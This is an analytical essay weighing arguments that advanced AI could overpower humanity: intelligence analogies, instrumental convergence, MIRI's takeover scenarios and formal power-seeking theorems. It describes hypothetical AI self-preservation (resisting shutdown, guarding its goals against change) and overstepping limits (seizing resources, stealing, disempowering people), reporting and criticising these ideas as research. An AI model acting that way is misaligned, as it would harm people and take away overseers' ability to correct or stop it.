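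These figures show that the human range in chess is wide, but 700 points is still a huge gap. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score less than 2% of the points on average against a perfect player. Leela can give a top-50 grandmaster a rook and still win most of their blitz games. The grandmaster knows the rules and a great deal about strategy, but a difference of degree is enough for Leela to win. Similarly, a person could understand the physical limits on a superintelligence and still have no idea how to beat it.

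The strongest reply to Vinding is that if human power comes from pooling knowledge across many brains, as he argues, AI may soon be better at pooling knowledge than people are. A language model starts with much of what humans have written, so it doesn't have to reinvent culture. Educating a person takes about twenty years, and most of what they know is lost when they die. A company can copy a trained model as often as its hardware allows, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. Copies can also work in parallel, much faster than people, and developers can combine what the copies learn. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a forum post, quotes an argument that AI systems able to do human-level work could earn money, rent more hardware and soon reach a "population" of billions.

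None of this requires any single machine to be far cleverer than Einstein. But it fits one of Vinding's conclusions, that a single machine is unlikely to overtake the world suddenly. Billions of AI workers would need data centres, electricity and customers, so people would probably see them coming. People could also use AI themselves. AI Impacts notes that AI could make events move too fast for meaningful human choice, but could also help people decide faster.

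### Uneven abilities

Yudkowsky's line and Urban's staircase both represent intelligence as a single quantity, which a superintelligence has far more of than a mouse. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that there is no such quantity, because minds combine many abilities in different proportions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" means little until someone specifies the ability being compared.

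The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point about present systems. In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, she acknowledges that AI has become much more skilful but questions the popular story that true artificial intelligence has therefore arrived. She also objects to loose metaphors and, according to NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, wants people to describe AI as computation that simulates specific tasks. Barnett's commenters might ask her for a rival comparison too, since that description makes AI sound tamer than it may turn out to be.

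Mitchell lists considerable successes for AI. AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. They have also contributed to major improvements in weather prediction and drug design. In 2024, AI researchers won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

Yet Mitchell also writes of these systems' "unpredictable errors" in a *Science* article quoted in RightsTech's *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024). When a person succeeds at a hard task, we can usually infer that they can do an easier one. That inference is less reliable for a model, which is why Mitchell and others call AI's intelligence jagged.

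Kelly's description therefore fits present AI well. An olympiad medal or Leela's skill at chess doesn't show that AI must also be good at strategy or persuasion. But unevenness protects people only if the weak spots are in abilities that an AI would need to take control. Chimpanzees' better working memory has not protected them from humans, and neither has gorillas' strength. Weak spots can also disappear, as they did in chess, where the best humans could beat every computer until the 1990s. And an AI could be superintelligent even if there is no single scale of intelligence, as long as it is far ahead of people in nearly every separate ability. Present models are not, so the disagreement is about whether the remaining gaps will close.

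### From ability to power

Even an AI that was better than people at every mental task would not automatically rule them. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that the gorilla comparison skips the step from ability to power. He quotes Bostrom telling NPR in 2015 that intelligence explains human power over other animals, so machines that exceeded it "could be very powerful relative to us". Brock replies that listeners come away with a picture of helplessness but don't learn which abilities would make people helpless. He says anyone making the argument should state what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Instead, podcast guests slide from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing".

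AI Impacts sets out the comparison as a "second species argument". The argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities, that a new "species" with still better abilities would dominate humans in the same way, and that AI will be such a species. AI Impacts lists several objections, including that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't obviously dominate them, and that powerful countries may control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. People can also resist in ways gorillas never could, such as by passing laws, forming alliances and cutting off the electricity.

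Elephants are a weak counterexample, because the argument is about intelligence combined with coordination, and elephants have nothing like human organisation. European colonies are a better one because they show that domination can be temporary, although some of the conquered peoples never regained control of their land.

Defenders try to fill the gap elsewhere. Carlsmith's six premises include separate claims about deployment, power-seeking and the failure to correct it. Kokotajlo's conquistadors overcame resistance by recruiting some of the people who resisted. But people might not resist at first. AI Impacts describes a scenario in which AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to it. A firm that insisted on human judgement would lose money to competitors that didn't. By the time anyone wanted to resist, AI might be running the factories,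 the banks and the security systems. But AI Impacts also points out that people already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. People might also keep AI systems in check by making them compete for customers, as companies do.

Brock also distinguishes having a goal in the engineering sense from wanting something as a person does. An AI could resist being switched off without fearing death. This distinction is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it does little to make AI safer. Brock accepts that software connected to important systems can do serious damage, and it could do so without feeling anything.

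### How metaphors affect opinion and policy

Part of Barnett's complaint is that these comparisons put false pictures into people's heads, and the evidence for this psychological claim is mixed. In *AI is Like…*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas (2023) collected 55 analogies for AI and argued that metaphors influence policy at every stage, from which inventions get funding to how judges rule. For example, the US military treated the internet as a "space", like land or sea, which supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. In copyright lawsuits, artists have called image generators "collage tools", which suggests copying, while others compare them to an art inspector who takes measurements, which suggests fair use. Maas recommends asking what other metaphor someone could have used and what each one hides. His cases show metaphors and policies occurring together, but people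 who stand to gain from a policy also choose metaphors that suit it.

Experiments can separate the two. In the best known, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus in a city. The participants wanted to cage or kill the beast, but to trace the source of the virus and prevent its spread. Other participants then read about crime in the invented city of Addison, described as either a wild beast or a virus. Most in both groups favoured tougher law enforcement, but the majority was larger among those who read about the beast. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* repeated the test with improvements, including a version without a metaphor, and found no difference between beast and virus.

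One experiment found that presenting language models as companions had a clear but small effect on how people saw them. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. A follow-up with 604 people found the same pattern, but the videos made little difference to how much people relied on an AI's answers to factual questions.

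Wording alone seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans articles about AI with or without human-like language. For example, one version said nobody understands how models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Combined across the two kinds of AI tested, the results favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures of opinion and were inconclusive on the other. Reading openly alarming articles gave a separate group of 97 people a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but the evidence on whether it made them more worried about losing control to AI was inconclusive.

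Broader framing has produced inconsistent results. In a nationally representative survey reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), people who had read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who had read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Obozintsev tried similar frames on students and found almost no effect.

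None of these experiments compared the gorilla analogy with the golden retriever analogy. The closest is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, an informal poll that included the second species argument. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3%, and the second species argument raised estimates less than arguments about people misusing AI or events moving too fast. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. Participants rated the control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven.

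## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to seek resources

The resource argument is based on what would help a machine achieve a harmless goal, so it doesn't depend on analogies with gorillas or ants. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) disputed the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. These include drives to protect itself and to acquire resources.

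### A robot that only wants to win at chess

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, warned that a chess robot would stop people from turning it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained the reasoning. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win any while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It has a reason to break into computers because more computing power would help it play better, and a reason to rob banks because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, or even murder, and Omohundro says it would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

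The tutors now seem dated, since no human could teach the chess engine Leela much, but chess engines still play better with more computing power. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave a version of the argument for self-protection simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. It says that a machine that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. Omohundro also recalled people at his lectures standing up, red in the face, to object.

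The robot is dangerous because its only goal is to play chess. Omohundro proposed giving AI systems cooperative goals as well, and restraining them with laws and enforcement, as societies do with human sociopaths.

He also had a reason to expect advanced AI to become an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could keep driving between them forever, wasting time and fuel without ending up anywhere it liked better. Rivals could also take its money with carefully chosen bets. An AI that could rewrite itself would look for flaws like this and remove them, and an agent with none left would behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

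Bostrom is less impressed by this kind of reasoning. He points out that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little by being slightly inconsistent. But the resource argument doesn't require perfect consistency, because a slightly inconsistent agent can still notice that more computing power would help.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in 2012. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of realising its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He names five:

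- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists can keep working on its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals: if someone changes them, it will stop pursuing the old ones.
- Cognitive enhancement: an agent that thinks better makes better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology produces more of what the agent values from the same inputs.
- Resource acquisition: matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

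Bostrom allows for exceptions. A program that can copy itself freely may have no reason to preserve any one copy, as long as some copy keeps working. Intelligence isn't worth having if it uses more resources than it helps to gain. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence without rivals would still have reason to seek resources. People often pile up wealth to gain status or attract partners, so one might object that an AI with nobody to impress might settle for enough computing power to run its own mind. Bostrom replies that an advanced AI could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. Acquiring matter and energy would also become extremely easy. If the observable universe is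 otherwise uninhabited, one successful self-copying probe could start colonising a large part of it. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to launch the probe, because it could use distant resources to protect that planet.

*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses an alien planet to show how someone can predict means without knowing ends. A traveller there finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. He can't tell whether the aliens were making cars or computers, but he can guess that intelligent beings built the structure to move matter and energy, because nearly any large manufacturing project requires that. The argument about AI applies the same inference in advance, to predict that a superintelligence would seek matter and energy for almost any goal.

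Arbital adds that a strategy is convergent only if it is better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but that is no reason to buy it if someone else sells one for $400. "Acquire more resources" passes this test fairly easily because it is so general. "Rob a bank" doesn't, because there may be easier ways to get money. Omohundro's reasoning therefore gives much more support to the prediction that the chess robot would want money than to the prediction that it would steal money.

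### Paperclips and atoms

Bostrom's examples of final goals include calculating the digits of pi, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser is by far the best known. Bostrom usually gets the credit because he described it in a 2003 paper on the ethics of AI, but Yudkowsky was also writing about AIs devoted to paperclips on a mailing list that year, and it is unclear who thought of it first.

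Many people read the paperclip story as a warning about badly worded orders, in which a factory owner asks for paperclips and gets far too many. MIRI worries more that developers have no reliable way to give an AI any particular goal, even a foolish one. On this view, the paperclips stand for whatever odd goal an AI happens to acquire in training.

Yudkowsky's most famous sentence is also about indifference: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." It comes from "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter that Yudkowsky (2007) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The surrounding passage is about an AI that has mastered molecular nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom, and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system.

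In a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky applied the point about atoms to the paperclip maximiser. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, the AI could make paperclips out of a person, so leaving the person alive means giving up whatever it could have made instead. The loss may be tiny, but an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to accept it unless the person is useful to it or could hurt it.

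### Why a modest goal may not be enough to make an AI modest

A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could obviously use more steel. The argument is more surprising when the task is small. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that it hasn't miscounted and that none are faulty.

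For example, an AI that has to prove a theorem might value success at 1 and failure at 0, so its expected value is its chance of success. It writes a proof that is 99% likely to be right. With more computing power, it could run extra rounds of checking, each of which removes 90% of the remaining risk of error.

| Extra rounds of checking | Chance that the proof is right | Expected value gained from the latest round |
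|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | – |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

After n rounds of checking, the chance of error is 0.01 × 0.1^n, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If checking has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, it always has a reason to check again and to acquire the computers it needs to do so. Arbital gives a similar example, in which an AI wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible. When it is already 99.9% likely to succeed, it can use up another star to raise that to 99.99%.

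The table also shows how quickly the reason to seek more resources weakens. If each round of checks sets the AI back by 0.0001 on the same scale, it will stop after two, because the third would gain it only 0.00009. If each round set it back a hundredth as much, it would do only two more. An AI with a modest goal will therefore keep acquiring resources without limit only if getting more has no drawback for it, or if the drawback keeps shrinking as the benefit does. Bostrom accepts this, and says his example applies to an agent that faces no relevant drawback.

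But harming people doesn't necessarily hinder the AI's goal. If the AI takes over someone else's data centre to check its proof, it needs to take the owner's loss into account only if its goal includes the owner's interests or the owner can do something about it.

### When the argument applies

The argument requires that more resources keep helping. According to Arbital, an AI has a reason to use every joule of energy it can get if, for any plan it might adopt, there is a slightly better plan that uses one more joule. This condition holds for making paperclips, making diamonds, and building a large and happy civilisation, so even a benevolent superintelligence would want resources.

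The argument doesn't apply to an AI that has a small task and also wants to disturb the world as little as possible. Arbital argues that few possible goals include both limits, so designers would have to add them deliberately. That may be right, but a count of possible goals is weak evidence about which goals developers will produce. Arbital also warns that a claim about convergence doesn't predict what any laboratory will build, and that limits can fail in unexpected ways. For example, if designers make an AI value having an off-switch, it might keep its own but build a successor without one.

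The AI must also care about the future far enough ahead to benefit from the resources it acquires. An AI that only wants to answer a question by noon has no use for a power station that will open next year. According to Bostrom, caring less about the distant future isn't enough to stop an AI from expanding if it discounts future costs and benefits at the same rate. Such an AI would now place very little value on what a probe launched in 100 million years would bring in, but it would also give very little weight to the probe's cost.

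MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue long-term goals because doing so would make it useful. It argues that finishing a long project in a surprising world takes persistence as well as skill. The chess engine Stockfish changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them, but it never stops trying to win. An AI that ran an engineering project this way would treat people who got in the way as just another obstacle. This is a good reason to expect an AI to persist within a project, but a weaker reason to expect it to have a goal that lasts from one project to the next, since Stockfish itself never pursues anything outside chess.

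Acquiring resources must also be easy and safe enough to be worthwhile, and other agents can make it harder or riskier. Bostrom says that expansion may not benefit an AI that lacks advanced technology or faces rivals of similar power. He admits that nobody fully understands what a superintelligence would have reason to do if it suspected that others existed. Omohundro lists ways to get resources from others, from trade to manipulation, theft, domination and murder. An AI surrounded by people who could punish theft might well choose trade. The argument therefore gives reason to expect violence mainly from an AI that could get away with it, so the resource step is much more alarming when combined with step 5, the claim that humans could not stop a superintelligence.

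The arguments above are all informal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments "primarily philosophical" and offer mathematical models of them.

### Three ways people could come to harm

An AI could take what it wanted without hurting anyone, for example by mining asteroids. But defenders of the argument expect that people would suffer, because the AI could use up what they need to live, get rid of them as a threat, or use their bodies as material.

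Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, emphasise that humans need scarce resources to survive and that an AI may have other uses for them. They suggest that superintelligent AIs could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If an AI covered a wheat field with solar panels, for example, people would lose the food grown there whether or not the AI knew they existed.

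MIRI adds that if an AI's self-copying machines multiplied exponentially, their heat and waste products could make the Earth uninhabitable "within a few months". People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, while the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. If machines released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much energy into space to stay in balance. Radiated energy rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 19%. By this rough calculation, the average surface temperature would go from about 15°C to about 70°C.

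Starting from today's human energy use, a 6,000-fold increase takes between 12 and 13 doublings. That would take about three months if the machines doubled their energy use every week, but more than a decade if they doubled it every year, which would give people time to notice and respond. MIRI's timing therefore depends on machinery that doubles about once a week, far faster than any human industry grows. Bacteria with enough food double much faster, so the rate isn't physically absurd, but nobody has built machines that can do it on an industrial scale. Most of the energy would also have to come from nuclear reactions or from space, because sunlight falling on ground panels would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway.

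An AI might also attack people because they could interfere with it, such as by trying to switch it off or change its goals. MIRI's main example is that people could build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a much more serious rival than they are. MIRI compares this to how the chess engine Stockfish captures pieces. It doesn't hate them, but capturing them leaves its opponent with fewer ways to stop it from winning.

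An AI has the most reason to fight people while they can still damage it. An AI so far ahead that nothing people did could affect it would have little reason to fight them, though it could still overheat the planet. An AI could also remove a threat without killing anyone. If it controlled every large computer and every weapon, it would not need to fear a second superintelligence, and people would be alive but disempowered.

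The atoms sentence suggests a third danger, that an AI would take people apart for their material. Bostrom makes the same point in a footnote, saying that human beings may be threats but are certainly "physical resources". But this is a very weak motive for killing people. About eight billion people, averaging roughly 60 kg each, have a total mass of about 5 × 10^11 kg. The Earth's crust has a mass of about 3 × 10^22 kg, which is 60 billion times as much. People are also made of ordinary elements, mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, and oxygen alone makes up nearly half of the crust.

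An AI that wanted matter would therefore have no reason to start with people. If it eventually dismantled the whole planet, it would take their bodies too, but they would have died long before from lack of food, air or a tolerable climate. The sentence works better as a vivid way of saying that people depend on matter and energy that an AI could use for something else. Whether an AI would leave them enough to live on is a separate question, since their needs are also small compared with what is available.

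### MIRI's current position

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book again gives waste heat as one way a superintelligence could kill people without meaning to. MIRI (May 2026) used slightly milder words, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds a superhuman AI using present methods.

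MIRI doesn't claim to know what such an AI would want, but it argues that this uncertainty shouldn't reassure us, because most possible goals would be bad for people. It compares the situation to a lottery, where a ticket either wins or loses but the chance of winning isn't 50%. The comparison is a fair reply to people who think ignorance makes good and bad outcomes equally likely. But it treats an AI's goal as something like a random draw, when developers train AI systems precisely to influence their goals. MIRI's confidence therefore depends heavily on its view that training can't reliably instil the goals developers want.

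The argument also depends on AI advancing quickly, according to critics who responded when MIRI posted its statement on the forum LessWrong in August 2025. One said that MIRI seemed to assume a very fast jump to superintelligence. This critic thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if AIs at about the human level existed for three years first, because people could study them and put them to work on safety.

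A defender replied with a story about a city that raises a dragon. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, everything the city learns about handling it is learned while it is too weak to burn the city down. The critic answered that lessons often carry over to new conditions, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that these lessons would not, the critic argued, MIRI would have to say what changes when an AI becomes strong enough to take over.

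## What the mathematical theorems on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most goals give an agent reason to acquire resources. Other researchers have since tried to prove this mathematically, or to prove the broader claim that most goals favour power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different goals. A theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold, so how much we can learn about AI from these theorems depends on how well real systems fit those assumptions.

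### Markov decision processes

Much of this work uses Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent that makes one choice after another. If the agent is a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is everything relevant about the present situation, such as the robot's location, its battery charge and which rooms are dirty. In each state the robot can take certain actions, such as turning left or returning to its dock. The model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

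A reward function is a rule that gives each state a number saying how good it is for the agent. A discount rate, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the agent passes through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, its total reward is

R(s0) + γR(s1) + γ²R(s2) + …

With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds only about 0.001 to the total. With γ = 0.99, it adds about 0.9. An agent with γ close to 1 is therefore patient.

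A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that gets the highest expected total reward from every state. In reinforcement learning, developers use rewards to train an agent towards better policies, but in complicated environments even an agent that beats every human rarely learns an optimal one.

### Why an indifferent agent would still take resources

The earliest of these theorems, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares published in 2016, also uses states and actions, but the agent cares only about the final state. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region and allocates its resources. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and tries to maximize the sum of these values. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that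 region has the same value.

The agent can have reason to take resources from such a region even though nothing that happens there matters to it. Suppose people live in a valley to which the agent is indifferent, and solar panels there would produce more energy than it takes to build them. The agent loses nothing it values by covering the valley with panels, and it can use the surplus energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the surplus lets the agent get a better result elsewhere than it could without the valley's resources, every optimal strategy takes resources from the valley.

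The agent may take the energy even if it cares a little about the valley. If the valley's condition can change the total value by at most 3, and the extra energy would add 5 elsewhere, the agent will still take the energy. If the valley's condition could change the total by 8, the theorem would no longer show whether the agent takes the energy.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from the valley. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe to illustrate how far it might go. Each region is a row of 0s, 1s and Xs, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0101 and want it to stay that way, and the agent is indifferent to that region. If the other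 regions start with at least four 0s, every optimal strategy burns all of the people's symbols or all but one, because the energy from each can turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. If the agent does care about the people's region, it still changes it, turning the 0s into 1s or burning them until at most one 0 is left.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find the informal argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The assumptions matter much more than the proofs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that having more resources can never hurt the agent, and that the agent pursues a single measure of value, knows the consequences of everything it could do, and always finds the best strategy. They also place the agent outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can damage it unless the modeller adds that possibility.

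The agent must also gain more from taking the resources than it uses up in taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this would be true of a superintelligence taking the Earth's resources. They note that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that living things hold about another 100 million joules per square metre. They add that richer sources elsewhere wouldn't protect the Earth, because an agent that could profit from both the asteroids and the Earth would use both, and that it would trade with people only if it gained more by trade than by force. The energy figures show that the Earth has resources to take, but not how much an agent would use up in taking them from people who fought back.

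The model refutes the common inference that an AI with no interest in people would ignore them, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would have no interest in people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest avoiding the danger by building AI systems that don't maximise anything, or by giving AI systems the right preferences about the places where people live.

### Power as the ability to do well under many reward functions

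The valley theorem starts with an agent whose preferences are known. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead ask what is optimal for most reward functions, using optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

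Here V*(s, γ, R) is the highest total reward that an agent with reward function R could expect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't change where it starts. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average reward per step, so if every state gave a reward of 1, every state would have a power of 1.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to state A, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can go to B, C or D. Once it reaches any of these four states, it stays there forever. An extremely patient agent cares almost entirely about the reward in the state where it ends up. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The power of A is then 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of the room is 3/4, the average of the highest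 of three such numbers.

The right door is optimal in three cases out of four, because the highest of the four rewards is equally likely to be at A, B, C or D, and three of those states are behind the right door. This is true for any continuous distribution of rewards, as long as each state's reward is drawn independently from that same distribution. If 999 final states lay behind the right door, it would be optimal 99.9% of the time.

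The general proof doesn't need independent rewards. It relies on symmetry. Take any reward function that makes the left door optimal, and swap A's reward with that of another final state:

| Change | Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Reward at D | Optimal door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Left |
| Swap A and B | 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| Swap A and C | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | Right |
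| Swap A and D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Right |

There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four states. The left door is optimal in 6 of them and the right door in 18. The argument works for any four different numbers.

Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among all the rearranged versions of a reward function. Under certain conditions, an action can't lose the vote if the possibilities it opens up include a copy of those the other action opens up. In the example, B alone is a copy of A, and C and D are extra. In the theorems, "most" reward functions means only that at least as many versions favour the action as oppose it. The majority can be much larger, as it is here, but the theorems don't guarantee that.

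Shutdown is like the left door, because it leads to one state that the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to many others. Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments of this kind, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player can reach thousands of final situations by staying alive but only one by dying immediately. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

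Seeking power can delay an agent in reaching its goal, so it isn't optimal by definition. Suppose one road leads to an inn by a lake, where a traveller can stay for good or walk on to a village with two more inns. Another road leads straight to the village. The lake road gives the traveller more power because it keeps all three inns available. But if each inn is equally likely to be the best, the best one is in the village two times out of three, and the direct road gets there sooner. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers, in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time.

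The definition of power can also count abilities nobody really has. Someone buying a lottery ticket could, in a sense, choose the winning number, and an optimal policy would choose it. Turner and colleagues suggest instead measuring power by the best policy the agent knows how to find.

A bigger limitation is that the vote counts every rearranged reward function equally. Suppose a household robot's reward function gives 10 for a tidy kitchen and 0 for a burning one. The version that swaps those rewards counts just as much, although no sensible developer would use it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to choose good reward functions, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.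 They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### Imperfect and trained agents

No real AI system is optimal in this sense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) finds the same tendency in any retargetable decision-maker, optimal or not. Retargetable means roughly that changing some setting, such as the decision-maker's goal, can redirect its choice to the larger set of outcomes.

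One example is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the 1 to any other number changes the choice from A to B, so five of the six numbers lead to B. If A is immediate death in Pac-Man and B is everything the player could do by staying alive, most of the numbers lead to survival, even though the rule doesn't plan or want anything. But the theorem doesn't apply to a "stubborn" rule that always picks A.

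This result also covers agents that make mistakes or see only part of their environment. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner took it as a warning that highly retargetable training methods may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

The theorem covers many decision-makers because it assumes little about them, but this also limits what it can predict. It still counts all possible settings equally. If developers managed to train an AI to accept shutdown whatever else they asked it to do, that AI would resemble the stubborn rule.

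In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider a trained agent that can choose whether to shut down in a new situation. Many reward functions may agree about everything that happened in training but disagree about the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar show that you can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, without changing any reward it received in training. The same training is therefore compatible both with a reward function that favours shutdown and with one that favours avoiding it.

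In the model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. For example, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. That is 20 if γ is 0.95, which is more than a single reward of 10, but only 2 if γ is 0.5. The result therefore requires a fairly patient agent.

This partly answers the objection that developers choose the reward function, because the rewards they choose constrain the agent only in the situations they train it on. But training may not be equally likely to produce every goal that fits those rewards. It might favour simple goals, or goals that generalise as developers hoped. Developers could also include shutdown in the training, and then swapping the rewards would change the training rewards.

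### Turner's later view

Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about how AI might go wrong. In his view, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* treated reward as the thing a trained agent tries to obtain. In practice, the training method uses reward to adjust the agent, which may end up pursuing something else. For example, a child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to love music and stop caring about the praise. The optimal policy for a reward function may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent trained with it will behave.

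A critic had raised a similar objection earlier, telling Turner that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complicated and require infinite computing power. Turner defended the idealisation as a first step, like physicists starting by treating a cow as a sphere. He later said that the critic had been right and that not listening had made his work much less useful. In March 2024 he also criticised the wider case for danger in a post called *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

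Turner still accepts the mathematics and thinks the theorems are informative about agents that make decisions by comparing outcomes, such as how many diamonds or paperclips each option would produce. But the theorems can't show whether training produces such agents, which is an empirical question.

### Tarsney's version

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves several theorems about the agent's own goals, which avoids confusing reward with what the agent wants. He also drops the assumptions about regions and discounted rewards. He is partly responding to the philosophers Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow, who doubt that earlier arguments establish that power is a convergent instrumental goal.

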